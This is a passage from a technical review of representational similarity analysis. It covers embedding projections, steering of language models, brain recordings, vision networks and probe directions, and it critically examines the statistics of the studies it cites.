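1. They chose twelve features for each domain. For animals, six were concrete (such as size, speed and furriness) and six were subjective (such as danger, cuteness and intelligence).
2. For each feature, they picked three objects at the low end and three at the high end, and averaged the nine differences between them. The direction for animal size runs from bird, rabbit and rat to lion, giraffe and elephant. None of these were among the ten test animals.
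3. They projected every test object onto the twelve directions, which gave it twelve coordinates.
4. They used linear regression to find the weights with which the twelve features best predicted the similarity ratings.
5. They left out one object at a time, fitted the weights to the 36 pairs among the other nine, and predicted the nine pairs that involved the missing object.

The second step uses objects where semantic projection uses adjectives, because "large" means something different for an animal than for a vehicle. Objects generally worked better. In the model trained on nature articles, the projections for size correlated with human size ratings at 0.93 with objects and 0.56 with adjectives. For danger, however, the best result for animals (0.68) came from adjectives in the model trained on all of Wikipedia. Each of these correlations is based on only ten items.

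With fitted weights, the predicted similarities correlated with the human ratings at up to 0.75 for animals and 0.78 for vehicles. Iordan and colleagues estimated that these were 92 and 90 per cent of the agreement among people, respectively. The best earlier prediction used features that people had rated by hand and reached 0.65.

The domain-trained models already reached 0.71 with full embeddings, so the top scores rose by only 0.04 for animals and 0.07 for vehicles. The paper reports both gains as significant (p = 0.030 and 0.020), but its bootstrap resampled pairs of objects instead of the objects themselves, which wrongly treats the 45 pairs as independent. Even if they were independent, a correlation of 0.71 would have a standard error of about 0.07. The difference between the two methods varies less than either correlation alone because both use the same animals, but ten animals are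 too few to establish a gain of 0.04. The improvement for the models trained on general text is more convincing because their full embeddings left much more room for improvement, at least for animals.

### What the directions add and what the weights add

The procedure first uses projection to discard everything outside a twelve-dimensional subspace, then uses the weights to stretch that subspace along some features and shrink it along others. For squared distances, giving a feature the weight *w* is the same as multiplying its direction by √*w*. In the full matrix, a feature's influence is proportional to its variance in the embeddings. The regression replaces those proportions with ones estimated from human similarity judgments.

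Iordan and colleagues tested the projection and the fitted weights separately. Projecting onto the twelve directions but using plain cosine distance, with no fitted weights, matched human judgments less well than the complete procedure. So did skipping the projection and fitting weights directly to the 100 original dimensions. The best match therefore required both selecting a small set of relevant features and fitting how much each one counts.

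The failure of the test without projection shows that having fewer dimensions helps, but it doesn't show that size, danger and the other ten features are the right dimensions. A regression with 100 weights and 36 pairs has infinitely many perfect solutions, and most of them will predict new pairs badly whatever the embeddings contain. A better control would fit twelve weights to twelve random directions, or to the first twelve principal components. If those predicted new pairs as well as the twelve features do, the regression would explain the improvement rather than the choice of features.

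The comparison with the full matrix is also uneven, because the weights are fitted to 80 per cent of the judgments that the method is meant to match, while the cosine distances are not fitted at all. Leaving out one object at a time guards against simple memorisation, but each predicted pair still includes one of the nine objects in the training data. Ordinary regression can also return a negative weight. Two animals would then count as more alike the more they differed on that feature, and the result would no longer be a distance.

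### How far a good projection has to depart from the full matrix

These reservations concern how much projection improves the match with human similarity judgments. They don't change the fact that when the full matrix matches those judgments poorly, a projected matrix can match them well only by differing from the full matrix.

A projected matrix's correlation with the full matrix limits how well it can match human ratings. A Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's mean. For animals, the full matrix of the model trained on all of Wikipedia correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.15, which is an angle of 81 degrees. If a projected matrix correlates with this full matrix at 0.95, an angle of 18 degrees, it is at least 81 − 18 = 63 degrees from the human ratings, so its correlation with them is at most 0.45. Any projected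 matrix that matches the ratings better must correlate less with the full matrix. By the same calculation, a projected matrix that correlated with the human ratings at 0.75 could correlate with the full matrix at no more than 0.77.

Low agreement with the full embedding is therefore neither a fault nor a merit in itself, at least when the question is how people judge similarity. A direction for the number of letters in an animal's name would probably also match the full matrix poorly, and it would match human judgments poorly too.

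### Steered language models

The same problem arises with steering, because a steered model is supposed to attend to one aspect of its items and ignore the rest. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used 46 roughly spherical plants and artefacts of widely varying size. On each trial, a person or a model saw a reference item and two options, and chose the option more similar to the reference in size or in kind. The researchers designed the trials so that the correct answer by size was always the wrong answer by kind.

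They tested two open models from Google, Gemma 2 with 9 and with 27 billion parameters, and steered them in several ways:

- Prompting simply told the model which criterion to use, with or without solved examples.
- The difference in means subtracted the average activation on prompts about one criterion from the average on prompts about the other, and the researchers added the result to the model's activations.
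- A task vector is the activation at the end of a prompt that contains solved examples but no instruction. The researchers pasted it into a new prompt that had no examples.
- In the smaller model only, they also added a single direction from a sparse autoencoder, a type of dictionary (a large set of concept directions learned together).

Accuracy was the share of correct choices. To find the structure behind these choices, the researchers collected at least 2,500 for each method and fitted a two-dimensional map in which the chosen option lies closer to the reference than the rejected one. They did the same for people. They then compared the maps by Procrustes analysis, which aligns two maps as closely as possible and reports a squared correlation. Like RSA, this method compares arrangements of items without regard to their coordinates, but the result is not an RSA correlation. The models'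 maps describe their behaviour after steering, not the distances between activations.

Without any stated criterion, the models mostly judged similarity by kind. Their maps had a squared correlation of 0.50 with the human map for kind and only 0.02 with the human map for size. Prompting was clearly more accurate than the three interventions on activations, and it also generally matched the human maps better. But higher accuracy did not always mean a closer match to the human maps. In the larger model, the difference in means and the task vector were about equally accurate, but the squared correlation with the human maps was 0.44 for the difference in means and 0.10 for the task vector. Task vectors also matched the human maps better in the smaller model (0.30) than in the larger one, although the larger one was more accurate.

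No method matched people well on size, even when prompting made the choices highly accurate. Studdiford and colleagues suspect that kind still influences people when they judge size, whereas prompting can remove that influence from a model. An orange and a tennis ball of the same diameter would then be at the same point on the model's map but some distance apart on the human one. If so, a direction that captured size perfectly would get every trial right and still be a poor account of human judgment, because it would leave out the influence of kind. The study did not test this explanation, but one could do so by using the regression of Iordan and colleagues, with size and kind as the two features, to estimate how much weight people give to kind when they judge size. Both models are also small by 2026 standards, so the ranking of the methods may have changed.

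A gap between matching people's answers and matching the structure of those answers also appears in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026). The paper reports that models came fairly close to human judgments of sentences, including sarcasm and slang, but that the correlations were substantially lower under RSA. Some drop is expected, since distance matrices usually correlate less than the ratings behind them. Agreement between people is the fairer standard because it drops for the same reason, and the models fell short of that too.

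Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, found the same kind of gap between steering methods, using a psychological theory instead of similarity judgments. Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges values on a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The researchers extracted a direction for each of 20 values, computed the cosines between the directions, and correlated them with the cosines that the circle predicts. In a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, a difference-in-means method reached a Spearman correlation of 0.46, and a method based on sparse autoencoders reached 0.51. Three methods that optimise a direction for its effect on the output steered about as well but reached only 0.03 to 0.12. The raw activations reached 0.22, so here, too, the better extraction methods matched the outside standard more closely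 than the representations they came from. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, overstate the evidence because they assume that the 190 pairs of values are independent. A permutation test over the 20 values would be more appropriate.

### Which human data?

Different kinds of human data do not agree closely with each other. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (Hussain, Mata and colleagues, 2024) used RSA to compare 26 sets of word vectors. Ten came from text, ten from behaviour (such as free associations, odd-one-out choices and ratings of sensory experience) and six from brain recordings or eye tracking. The average RSA correlation between text and behaviour was 0.20, close to the average of 0.22 between two behavioural sets. Text sets correlated with one another at 0.41. A projected matrix that matches similarity ratings well may therefore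 match free associations badly, so researchers should name the kind of judgment they want to explain.

An RSA correlation of 0.20 also doesn't show how the two kinds of vectors differ. To find out, Hussain and colleagues assembled psychNorms, a collection of 292 word properties, most of them rated by people, and trained linear probes to predict each property from each set of vectors. The best text vectors were better at predicting part of speech and the age at which children learn a word, while the best behavioural vectors were better at predicting emotional properties, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, despite coming from far less data. Adding behavioural vectors to text vectors also improved these predictions more than adding a second set of text vectors did. Each kind of vector contains information that the other lacks, so their low correlation is no reason to discard either.

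The brain data are harder to interpret. They correlated at 0.09 with text, 0.03 with behaviour and 0.12 with one another, and the probes did slightly worse on them than predicting the average rating for every word would have. The recordings were noisy and covered few words, so we can't tell from these results whether the brain data have a different geometry or whether that geometry was measured badly.

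## Brain signals and vision networks: one strong dimension can carry the correlation

Brain recordings can match a semantic distance matrix poorly because of noise, but also because a single strong dimension can dominate the matrix. Cox, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space*, studied this problem in the anterior (front) temporal lobes. When disease damages this region, people lose knowledge of living and non-living things alike, so many researchers believe that it holds a general map of meaning. Yet 18 of 24 studies that used RSA to search the brain for semantic structure found none there. An earlier study with electrodes on the surface of the region found a correlation with a detailed semantic matrix. But the recordings correlated just as well with a matrix that encoded only whether each item was animate,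 as if the region distinguished animals from objects and little else. Cox and colleagues suspected that the analysis was at fault, so they tested it on simulated signals whose content they knew.

### Five simulated codes

Their target matrix came from feature norms, lists of the features people name for each item. Each of the 100 items, half of them animate, became a row of ones and zeros marking which features people had named for it. The researchers centred each feature and computed the cosine similarity between every two rows. They then split the target matrix into perpendicular components by singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis.

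The first component accounted for 81.1 per cent of the matrix's variance. It separated animate from inanimate items and, to some extent, the categories within each group. The second (4.4 per cent) mainly separated kinds of animals, and the third (4.0 per cent) mainly separated kinds of objects.

Each simulated brain region had 24 features, which stood in for voxels or electrodes. Twelve of them took random values, and the other twelve followed one of five codes. Cox and colleagues added noise at 11 levels, ran each simulation 20 times per level, and computed the Pearson correlation between the region's similarity matrix and the target.

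| Code | Content of the 12 informative features | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 or −1 for animate or inanimate | Strong at every noise level |
| Component 1 | Graded position on component 1 | Strong |
| Component 2 | Graded position on component 2 | Weak, falling to zero with noise |
| Component 3 | Graded position on component 3 | Weak, falling to zero with noise |
| Full | Four features for each component | No better than the binary code, often worse |

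The binary code contained no information about how a wolf differs from a rabbit. It still matched the graded target at least as well as the code with all three components, so a researcher who saw only these correlations would have picked the wrong code.

The variance formula from the worked example explains the weak results for components 2 and 3. A single component correlates with the whole matrix at roughly the square root of its share of the matrix's variance. Without noise, that gives 0.90 for the first component, 0.21 for the second and 0.20 for the third. A region that perfectly recorded the kinds of animals would therefore correlate with the whole matrix at only about 0.21, and the random features and measurement noise would lower this.

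The full code did worse than the binary one partly because it divided its twelve informative features among three components. With only four features per component, the noise left after averaging is √3, or about 1.7, times as large as when all twelve carry the same signal. Also, if the full code gives its three components equal variance, its similarity matrix correlates with the target at only about 0.76 even without noise, because the target weights the first component far more heavily than the other two.

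### The block effect

The same thing can happen whenever a concept splits the items into two distant groups. When the items are sorted by group, the distance matrix has two blocks of small distances along its diagonal and large distances elsewhere. Any method that finds the split reproduces these blocks, which alone are enough for a high RSA correlation.

Two methods can correlate strongly even if they agree only on how to split the items into two groups. One hundred items in two equal groups form 4,950 pairs, about half within a group and half between groups. Suppose both methods place every between-group pair farther apart than every within-group pair, but otherwise order the pairs in unrelated ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, the within-group pairs then have an average rank of 0.25 and the between-group pairs 0.75. This difference accounts for a variance of 1/16, out of a total of 1/12 for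 evenly spread ranks. The Spearman correlation between the methods is the ratio of these variances, 0.75.

A matrix that records only the split correlates even more strongly with either method's matrix, at √0.75, or 0.87. If the two methods also partly agree on the order within each half of the ranks, with an average rank correlation of *w*, their RSA correlation is 0.75 + 0.25*w*. A graded matrix therefore fits better than the binary one only if *w* is above about 0.46. Kendall's tau-a, which Nili and colleagues recommend when a matrix has many ties, does not have this bias toward the binary matrix. Under tau-a, the binary matrix and a graded matrix with the right split but an unrelated order within each half both score 0.50, so any real agreement on that order gives the graded matrix a higher score.

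Interpretability researchers often work with two-class concepts, such as true and false statements or harmful and harmless requests. If two probes both separate the classes by a wide margin, an RSA correlation of 0.75 between them gives no information beyond their accuracy. The two perfect classifiers in the worked example could have a correlation of −0.66 only because the groups were not far apart. The effect is weaker when the groups differ in size. With 10 positive items and 90 negative ones, the split alone gives a Spearman correlation of 0.45.

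The usual remedy is to compute RSA within each group separately. In the example, each group of 50 items has 1,225 pairs, and the correlation over them would be zero on average, which shows that the methods share only the split. To keep all the pairs, a researcher can instead run a permutation test that shuffles items only within their groups. Every shuffle preserves the split, so the p-value reflects agreement beyond the split.

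However, a null result within groups is only weak evidence that there is no structure. There are fewer pairs within groups, and the distances between them are small, so the same amount of noise hides structure more easily. This mattered in the recordings from the anterior temporal lobes.

### Predicting each component separately

Cox and colleagues proposed an alternative, representational similarity learning, which they adapted from earlier work. It uses the target matrix only to give each item a coordinate on each component, then tests whether the recordings can predict these coordinates.

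1. Split the target matrix into components, so that each of the 100 items has three coordinates.
2. Set aside ten items, five animate and five inanimate, and fit a regression that predicts the coordinates of the other 90 from their recordings.
3. Predict the coordinates of the ten items, and repeat with the next ten until every item has a prediction.
4. Correlate predicted and true coordinates for each component, first over all items, then among animate items only, then among inanimate items only.

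On the simulated data, this procedure distinguished all five codes. With the binary code, the predictions for component 1 were good over all items but did not correlate with the truth within either group. Each single-component code predicted only its own component, and the full code predicted all three.

The researchers then returned to the recordings in which RSA had found only the animate–inanimate distinction. Ten patients awaiting brain surgery, most for epilepsy, each had 6 to 32 electrodes on the underside of the region while they named line drawings of the same 100 items. One second of recording from 20 electrodes gave 2,000 numbers per item, so the regression needed a penalty.

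They compared two penalties, LASSO and group-ordered-weighted LASSO. Both give most measurements a weight of zero, but the second also gives similar weights to correlated measurements and makes each surviving measurement contribute to every component. Over the full one-second window, LASSO recovered only the first component, while group-ordered-weighted LASSO also recovered the second, both over all items and among the animate ones. In 100-millisecond windows, all three components were predictable, but the third only in windows that began 200 to 300 milliseconds after the drawing appeared. The evidence for the third component is the weakest because it depended on both the penalty and the window.

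Ordinary RSA on the same recordings again gave nearly equal correlations for the graded and binary targets. When it was restricted to either the animate or the inanimate items, its correlations were indistinguishable from zero in every window, including those where the regression reliably predicted differences within a group.

When Cox and colleagues rebuilt a similarity matrix from the predicted coordinates, it correlated with the target 6 to 13 times as strongly as the raw recordings did. This comparison favours their method, because the regression uses the target to learn which measurements matter, whereas RSA does no fitting. Their better evidence is that predictions within each group exceeded those from shuffled data. This is compatible with the RSA result, because regression can recover the finer distinctions from the recordings even if they contribute little to the distances between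 whole patterns of activity. Similarly, a danger direction can predict danger well but have a low correlation with the full matrix.

### Shared dimensions in vision networks

Researchers have tested this in vision networks by removing dimensions and checking whether the correlation falls. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, studied which dimensions of an image network correspond to human vision. They took the principal components of each network layer and scored each component's universality by predicting it from the activations of other networks. A score near 1 means that the other networks contain the same dimension, and a score near 0 means that only one network has it. They computed a second score by predicting each component from functional MRI (fMRI) scans of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs. The scans came from the Natural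 Scenes Dataset.

Most of the more than 200,000 components examined were specific to one network and had little relation to brain activity. But the brain scans best predicted the few components that nearly all the trained networks shared. This was true whether the networks differed in random starting weights, architecture or training task.

Chen and Bonner then used ordinary RSA to compare each network with visual cortex, first using the network's full activations and then only its 10 or 5 most universal dimensions. For the trained networks, the correlation rose slightly with the reduced set, so the hundreds of other dimensions had contributed nothing to the match.

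This may be because networks and brains share a small core of visual dimensions, as Chen and Bonner conclude. Another possible reason is that universal dimensions also tend to be large principal components. Small components barely affect the distances, so removing most of them would have little effect even if the brain did share them. Comparing the ten most universal dimensions with the ten largest components would help separate the two explanations.

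Other results in the paper suggest that size doesn't fully explain a dimension's universality. When the researchers controlled for a component's rank, the Spearman correlation between universality and similarity to the brain fell from 0.61–0.68 to 0.29–0.40 across the three sets of trained networks. They also compared dimensions from late network layers with embeddings of written captions for the same photographs. The 100 most universal dimensions had an RSA correlation of 0.37 with the captions, and the 100 least universal had none. Universal dimensions of untrained networks had a correlation of only 0.05 and mostly reflected simple properties such as brightness gradients.

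### Trimming a network and retraining it

If a few large components carry the match with the brain, deleting the rest might improve any network. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* tests this idea on networks that learned very few categories. The categories came from splitting images at the median of each leading principal component of an existing network's image embeddings, so three splits give eight classes. Networks trained from scratch on as few as eight classes matched human visual cortex at least as well as a network trained on the usual 1,000, and they matched human similarity judgments clearly better. These judgments came from 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three objects.

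The researchers then reduced a coarsely trained network and the 1,000-class network to their leading *k* components, for *k* from 1 to 50, using the reconstruction method from the worked example. From *k* = 3 onwards, the coarsely trained network matched both the brain data and the similarity judgments better. If coarse training had only discarded the smaller components of a richer representation, the two networks should have matched the brain about equally well when both kept just a few components. Coarse training had changed the leading components themselves, so trimming the 1,000-class network could not reproduce them.

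The researchers also computed RSA row by row to find out whether a few categories of objects produced the advantage. Each row of a distance matrix contains one object's distances to all the others. Correlating an object's row in the network's matrix with the same row in the human matrix gives that object its own score. The eight-class network scored higher for 82 per cent of the 1,854 objects and had the higher average in all ten categories they examined. The gain was largest for living things and smallest for body parts and clothing.

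Row-by-row RSA is useful for finding the items on which two methods disagree, but it doesn't remove the block effect. A gorilla's row contains its distances to other animals and to engines and asparagus, so a network that only moves animals away from everything else improves every animal's row. Human similarity judgments have strong blocks for animals, food and vehicles, and so do the coarsely trained networks. To see whether coarse training also improves the finer distinctions, one could restrict each row to objects of the same category.

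Other evidence in the paper points to the weighting of broad distinctions. The researchers also fitted a regression from network activations to each voxel, which can reweight the dimensions freely. In this test, the coarsely trained networks came close to the 1,000-class network and matched it by 32 classes, but did not clearly surpass it. The choice of broad distinctions also matters, since networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels matched high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network did.

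### Similar alignment from different dimensions

A match between two matrices can depend on more than a few dimensions. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used the same human odd-one-out judgments and ran the task on an image classifier, VGG-16. For each set of three images, they compared the classifier's activations and counted the image outside the most similar pair as its choice. They derived 70 dimensions for the network from 20 million such choices, and 68 dimensions for people from the human choices. In both cases, each object had positive values on only a few dimensions, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret.

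The similarity matrices of people and the network had a Pearson correlation of 0.55. But raters labelled most of the human dimensions as semantic, such as being an animal or food, whereas the network relied more on visual properties, such as colour and roundness, or on mixtures of semantic and visual properties. Even dimensions that looked alike differed. The network's closest counterpart to the human animal dimension also had high values for cages and mesh, and low values for some animals. Photographs of animals often contain cages, so the two dimensions can rank most images similarly without representing the same property.

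Mahner and colleagues added the network's dimensions one by one and needed 40 to reach 95 per cent of the variance in the human matrix that the network could explain. This is a counterexample to Chen and Bonner's results, though the two counts are not directly comparable because principal components put as much variance as possible into the first few dimensions. Dimensions that apply to only a few objects each must divide a broad contrast, such as natural against man-made, among many of them. The number of dimensions behind an RSA correlation therefore depends partly on how one splits the representation.

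The difference between people and the network was larger when the researchers measured how much each dimension mattered for a choice, which they did by removing the dimension and recomputing the probability of that choice. Semantic dimensions were even more important for people than their number suggested. People and the network sometimes made the same choice based on different dimensions. An RSA correlation of 0.55 is consistent with these differences, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence that people and the network use the same concepts.

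### Do untrained networks beat trained ones?

A recent dispute about the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input, shows how normalisation can decide which dimension dominates. Several studies had found that networks with random, untrained weights matched V1 at least as well as trained networks. If that is correct, much of the resemblance between networks and early vision comes from the architecture rather than from learning.

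Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, found that image size affected how trained and untrained networks compared. He trained small networks on images 32 pixels wide and compared them with three people's fMRI responses to 720 photographs of objects. With photographs 32 pixels wide, an untrained network and one trained by backpropagation, the standard training method, had almost the same RSA correlation with V1 (0.045 and 0.046). At 224 pixels, the untrained network's correlation rose to 0.053 and the trained network's fell to 0.023, a gap of 0.030. The gap was just as large when he shrank the larger photographs to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, so their finer detail did not cause it.

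These correlations are small, but the lower bound of the noise ceiling was only 0.051, so a gap of 0.030 is large for data this noisy. Still, neither network explained more than a matrix built only from each photograph's average brightness, which reached 0.054.

In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) traced the untrained network's advantage to normalisation and revised his earlier conclusion. He standardised each network unit by subtracting its average over all images and dividing by its standard deviation. This changed the gap at 224 pixels from +0.030 to −0.011, putting the trained network ahead. The growth in the gap from 32 to 224 pixels fell from 0.031 to 0.002.

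The division makes units that vary little count as much as those that vary a lot, as it did for the projections in the worked example. The subtraction also matters, though less obviously, because correlation distance subtracts each image's average over units but not each unit's average over images. If some units respond strongly to every image and others weakly, all the patterns share a profile.

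For example, suppose that each image's pattern is the shared profile multiplied by an amplitude, plus a part of length 1 that is unrelated to the profile and to the other images. Let the profile have length 1 and average zero over the units. Two images with amplitude 3 then have a correlation of 9/10, so their correlation distance is 0.10. Two images with amplitude 1 are 0.50 apart, and an image of each kind gives a distance of 0.33. In each case the images have only the profile in common, so their distances depend only on how strongly each expresses it.

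Voxels have such a profile too. Leutenegger had normalised each voxel over the whole experiment, but each person saw all 720 photographs in a single session, so that session's average response remained in the data. Removing it reduced the gap from +0.030 to +0.005. He then predicted that the untrained advantage, which had been absent in the Natural Scenes Dataset, would appear if he used the dataset's raw responses. He recorded this prediction before downloading them, and it held for all eight people.

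The table gives the untrained network's result minus the trained network's, so a positive number means the untrained network scored higher. The first five rows are differences in RSA correlation. The last row is the difference in how well a ridge regression on the network's activations predicted voxel responses to new images.

| Analysis | 720 object photographs, 3 people | Natural Scenes Dataset, 8 people |
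|---|---|---|
| Raw voxel responses, correlation distance | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Voxels normalised over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Voxels normalised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| Raw voxel responses, standardised network units | +0.002 | −0.004 |
| Voxels normalised within each session, Euclidean distance | +0.023 | −0.003 |
| Ridge regression | −0.043 | −0.054 |

The untrained network's distances followed the shared profile more closely than the trained network's did. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a matrix built only from each image's amplitude correlated at 0.56 with the untrained network's matrix, 0.21 with the trained network's, and 0.88 with the matrix for the raw brain responses. But the untrained network was hardly better at predicting which images had a high amplitude in the brain. The correlation with the brain's amplitudes was 0.189 for the untrained network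 and 0.187 for the trained one. The untrained network did better in RSA because one dimension dominated both its distances and the brain's. When Leutenegger removed the amplitude structure from both matrices, the gap between the two networks' RSA scores went from +0.116 to −0.009.

Ridge regression avoids the problem because it fits a separate constant for each voxel, which accounts for the voxel's average response. With ridge regression, the trained network scored higher in both datasets.

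Leutenegger also tried 28 distinct combinations of distance and normalisation on the object photographs. The untrained network was reliably ahead in 5, reliably behind in 9, and the other 14 results were inconclusive. In the Natural Scenes Dataset with its standard normalisation, no combination favoured the untrained network. With raw responses, only the combination behind his original claim did. A researcher who tried only one of these analyses could therefore have published either ranking.

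His explanation is convincing for the Natural Scenes Dataset but incomplete for the object photographs. With the photographs, an advantage of 0.021 remained after he removed the amplitude structure from raw responses, and the untrained network did better under Euclidean distance however he normalised the voxels. Subtracting a common profile cannot change Euclidean distances, so something else must explain that result. Most of the RSA analyses were exploratory, and 24 of the 88 predictions he wrote down in advance failed. The networks he tested were also poor models of V1. In the Natural Scenes Dataset they reached only 10 to 15 per cent of the noise ceiling's lower bound, and simple maps of brightness and contrast predicted voxel responses better than either network.

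He recommends normalising voxels within each session and reporting whether the ranking survives centring the network's units. The same check applies to language models with high anisotropy. Unless the average embedding is subtracted, cosine and correlation distances can largely reflect how strongly each item points along it, and two full matrices can then correlate highly for reasons unrelated to any concept. The check would also be useful for the coarsely trained vision networks, whose comparison with recordings from macaque V1 used correlation distance without centring each network unit over the images. The untrained version matched best in that comparison.

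## Probes of equal accuracy that point in different directions

Even with the same model and labels, the choice of extraction method can matter as much as normalisation did for the vision networks. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a forum post from a 2023 training programme for alignment researchers, compared several methods for extracting the concept of utility, or how pleasant a described situation is.

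### Directions for utility

The dataset consists of pairs of short descriptions, with a label for the more pleasant one. For example, one pair compares forgetting to wear a mask at a nursing home with forgetting it at a pet store, and the pet store counts as more pleasant. The labels only compare the two descriptions in a pair and give no absolute ratings. The researchers inserted each description into a prompt about the amount of happiness in the scenario and ran it through the chat version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. They then extracted directions at each layer from half of the roughly 13,700 training pairs, using these methods:

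- The difference in means averaged the differences between the better and the worse description of each pair.
- Logistic regression learned to classify those differences.
- Principal component analysis took the first component, either of all the descriptions or of the paired differences.
- K-means clustering split the descriptions into two clusters without using labels, and the direction ran from one cluster's centre to the other's.
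- The single-prompt method subtracted the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love".

Each direction was tested on about 4,800 new pairs by subtracting one embedding from the other and checking whether the sign of the difference's projection onto the direction matched the label. Logistic regression did best, with about 83 per cent of the pairs correct. "Love" minus "Hate" reached about 78 per cent without any training data, and random directions reached about 60 per cent.

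These accuracies don't determine how often two methods agree. Methods that score 83 and 78 per cent could give different answers on as few as 5 per cent of the pairs, if the 78 per cent method also fails wherever the other does, or on as many as 39 per cent, if they never fail on the same pair.

The random directions did well partly because the researchers flipped every direction to point towards higher utility. But flipping alone doesn't explain a score of 60 per cent. If the differences varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions of this model's embeddings, and logistic regression found the best direction, a random direction would average only 50.5 per cent. With only about ten such dimensions, it would average 60 per cent. In ten equal dimensions, two unrelated directions have an average centred RSA correlation of 0.1, so an RSA comparison of these methods would need a random baseline too.

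At layer 15, a middle layer, most of the directions had high cosine similarity with one another. The direction from logistic regression had low cosine similarity with all of them, despite its higher accuracy.

Logistic regression was also considerably worse than the other methods for steering in later layers, although most methods worked. To test steering, the researchers had the model continue 500 truncated descriptions, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive.

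In a final test, the researchers removed each direction from the embeddings and trained a new classifier on the other half of the training pairs. If a direction captures everything the embeddings encode linearly about utility, the new classifier should do no better than chance. Removing the logistic regression direction or "Love" minus "Hate" made no visible difference to the new classifier's performance. Only removing the difference in means or the first component of the paired differences erased the concept well, and even then some information remained.

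The most accurate direction can be the least useful one to remove. In the earlier example, the embedding's first entry is the concept plus sentence length, and its second entry is sentence length alone. The probe's direction, (1, −1), isolates the concept. Removing it leaves the sum of the two entries, which is the concept plus twice the length, so a new classifier can still detect the concept. Removing the difference in means, (1, 0), leaves only length, even though that direction mixes the concept with length.

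### Why a probe turns away from the difference in means

Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' mean embeddings and Σ the covariance of the embeddings within each group. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the direction that separates them best is Σ⁻¹Δ, known as Fisher's linear discriminant. Logistic regression finds the same direction with enough data. The discriminant divides the difference in means along each principal axis of the within-group noise by the variance on that axis. A noisy axis therefore gets less weight than a less noisy one when the means differ equally on both.

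Suppose that two groups of equal size differ by 2 on each of two axes, and that the variance within groups is 16 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The difference in means is (2, 2). The discriminant is (2/16, 2/1), which points almost along the second axis, and its cosine with the difference in means is 0.75. For a large sample, using the centred version of RSA, the two directions compare as follows:

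| | Difference in means | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| RSA correlation with the full matrix | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| RSA correlation with a matrix of the labels | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The noisy first axis dominates the full matrix. The difference in means keeps that axis, so its distances follow the full embedding closely and the labels poorly. The discriminant drops most of that axis, so its distances follow the labels closely and the full embedding poorly. The RSA correlation between the two projected matrices is only 0.37.

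Researchers in brain imaging call the discriminant a filter and the difference in means a pattern. The filter is the better detector, whereas the pattern describes how the average embedding changes when the concept is present. Multiplying the filter by the covariance of all the embeddings recovers the pattern, up to a scale factor. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) illustrates the difference with two groups. As their noise becomes more correlated, the filter rotates away from the pattern and becomes more accurate, while the pattern does not change. The two point in the same direction if the noise is equal in all directions, or if the difference in means lies along a principal axis of the noise.

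*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares directions of the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where I is the identity matrix, for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A large λ gives the difference in means, and a smaller λ adjusts more strongly for noise. The best probe of this form had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. At the small-λ end of the range, the cosine with the difference in means was only 0.25 to 0.46.

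Steering consistently worked best with directions closer to the difference in means. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker made each one disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. With λ equal to the average within-group variance, which is close to the best setting for probing, the direction had 21 to 64 per cent of the difference in means' steering effect for truthfulness. For sentiment it had 76 to 100 per cent, but this fell to 22 to 54 per cent when they used the same texts for probing and steering. The one reversal was for Gemma's truthfulness with matched texts, where the same setting steered better than the difference in means, mainly because the difference in means had lost most of its effect.

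These results suggest a second explanation for the poor steering in the utility study. Its researchers suspected that logistic regression had picked up spurious correlations, which help with classification but don't affect the model's output. But a probe can also put weight on a property unrelated to the concept, like sentence length in the example, because this cancels noise. Testing the probe on descriptions from a different source might help separate the two explanations, since a spurious correlation is unlikely to hold in the new data.

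Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, which can make RSA misleading on training examples. As λ approaches zero, all the training examples in a group get the same projection. The projected matrix then has only two values, zero within groups and a constant between them, so any two probes fitted this closely have an RSA correlation of 1 on their training examples. This is another reason to compare probes on held-out items.

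Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same pattern in image networks. They altered images, for example by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, and measured how the alteration changed the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network, the difference in means was closer to this change than the weights of an SVM were, although the SVM weights generally separated the images better. This standard favours the difference in means, which is also a difference between activations with and without the concept.

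Logistic regression and the difference in means sometimes give nearly the same direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), their average cosine was 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion in two models. For honesty, it was 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model, where the groups overlapped more. But even with a cosine of about 0.95, projections onto the two directions can differ greatly, as they did for the danger direction tilted by 18 degrees.

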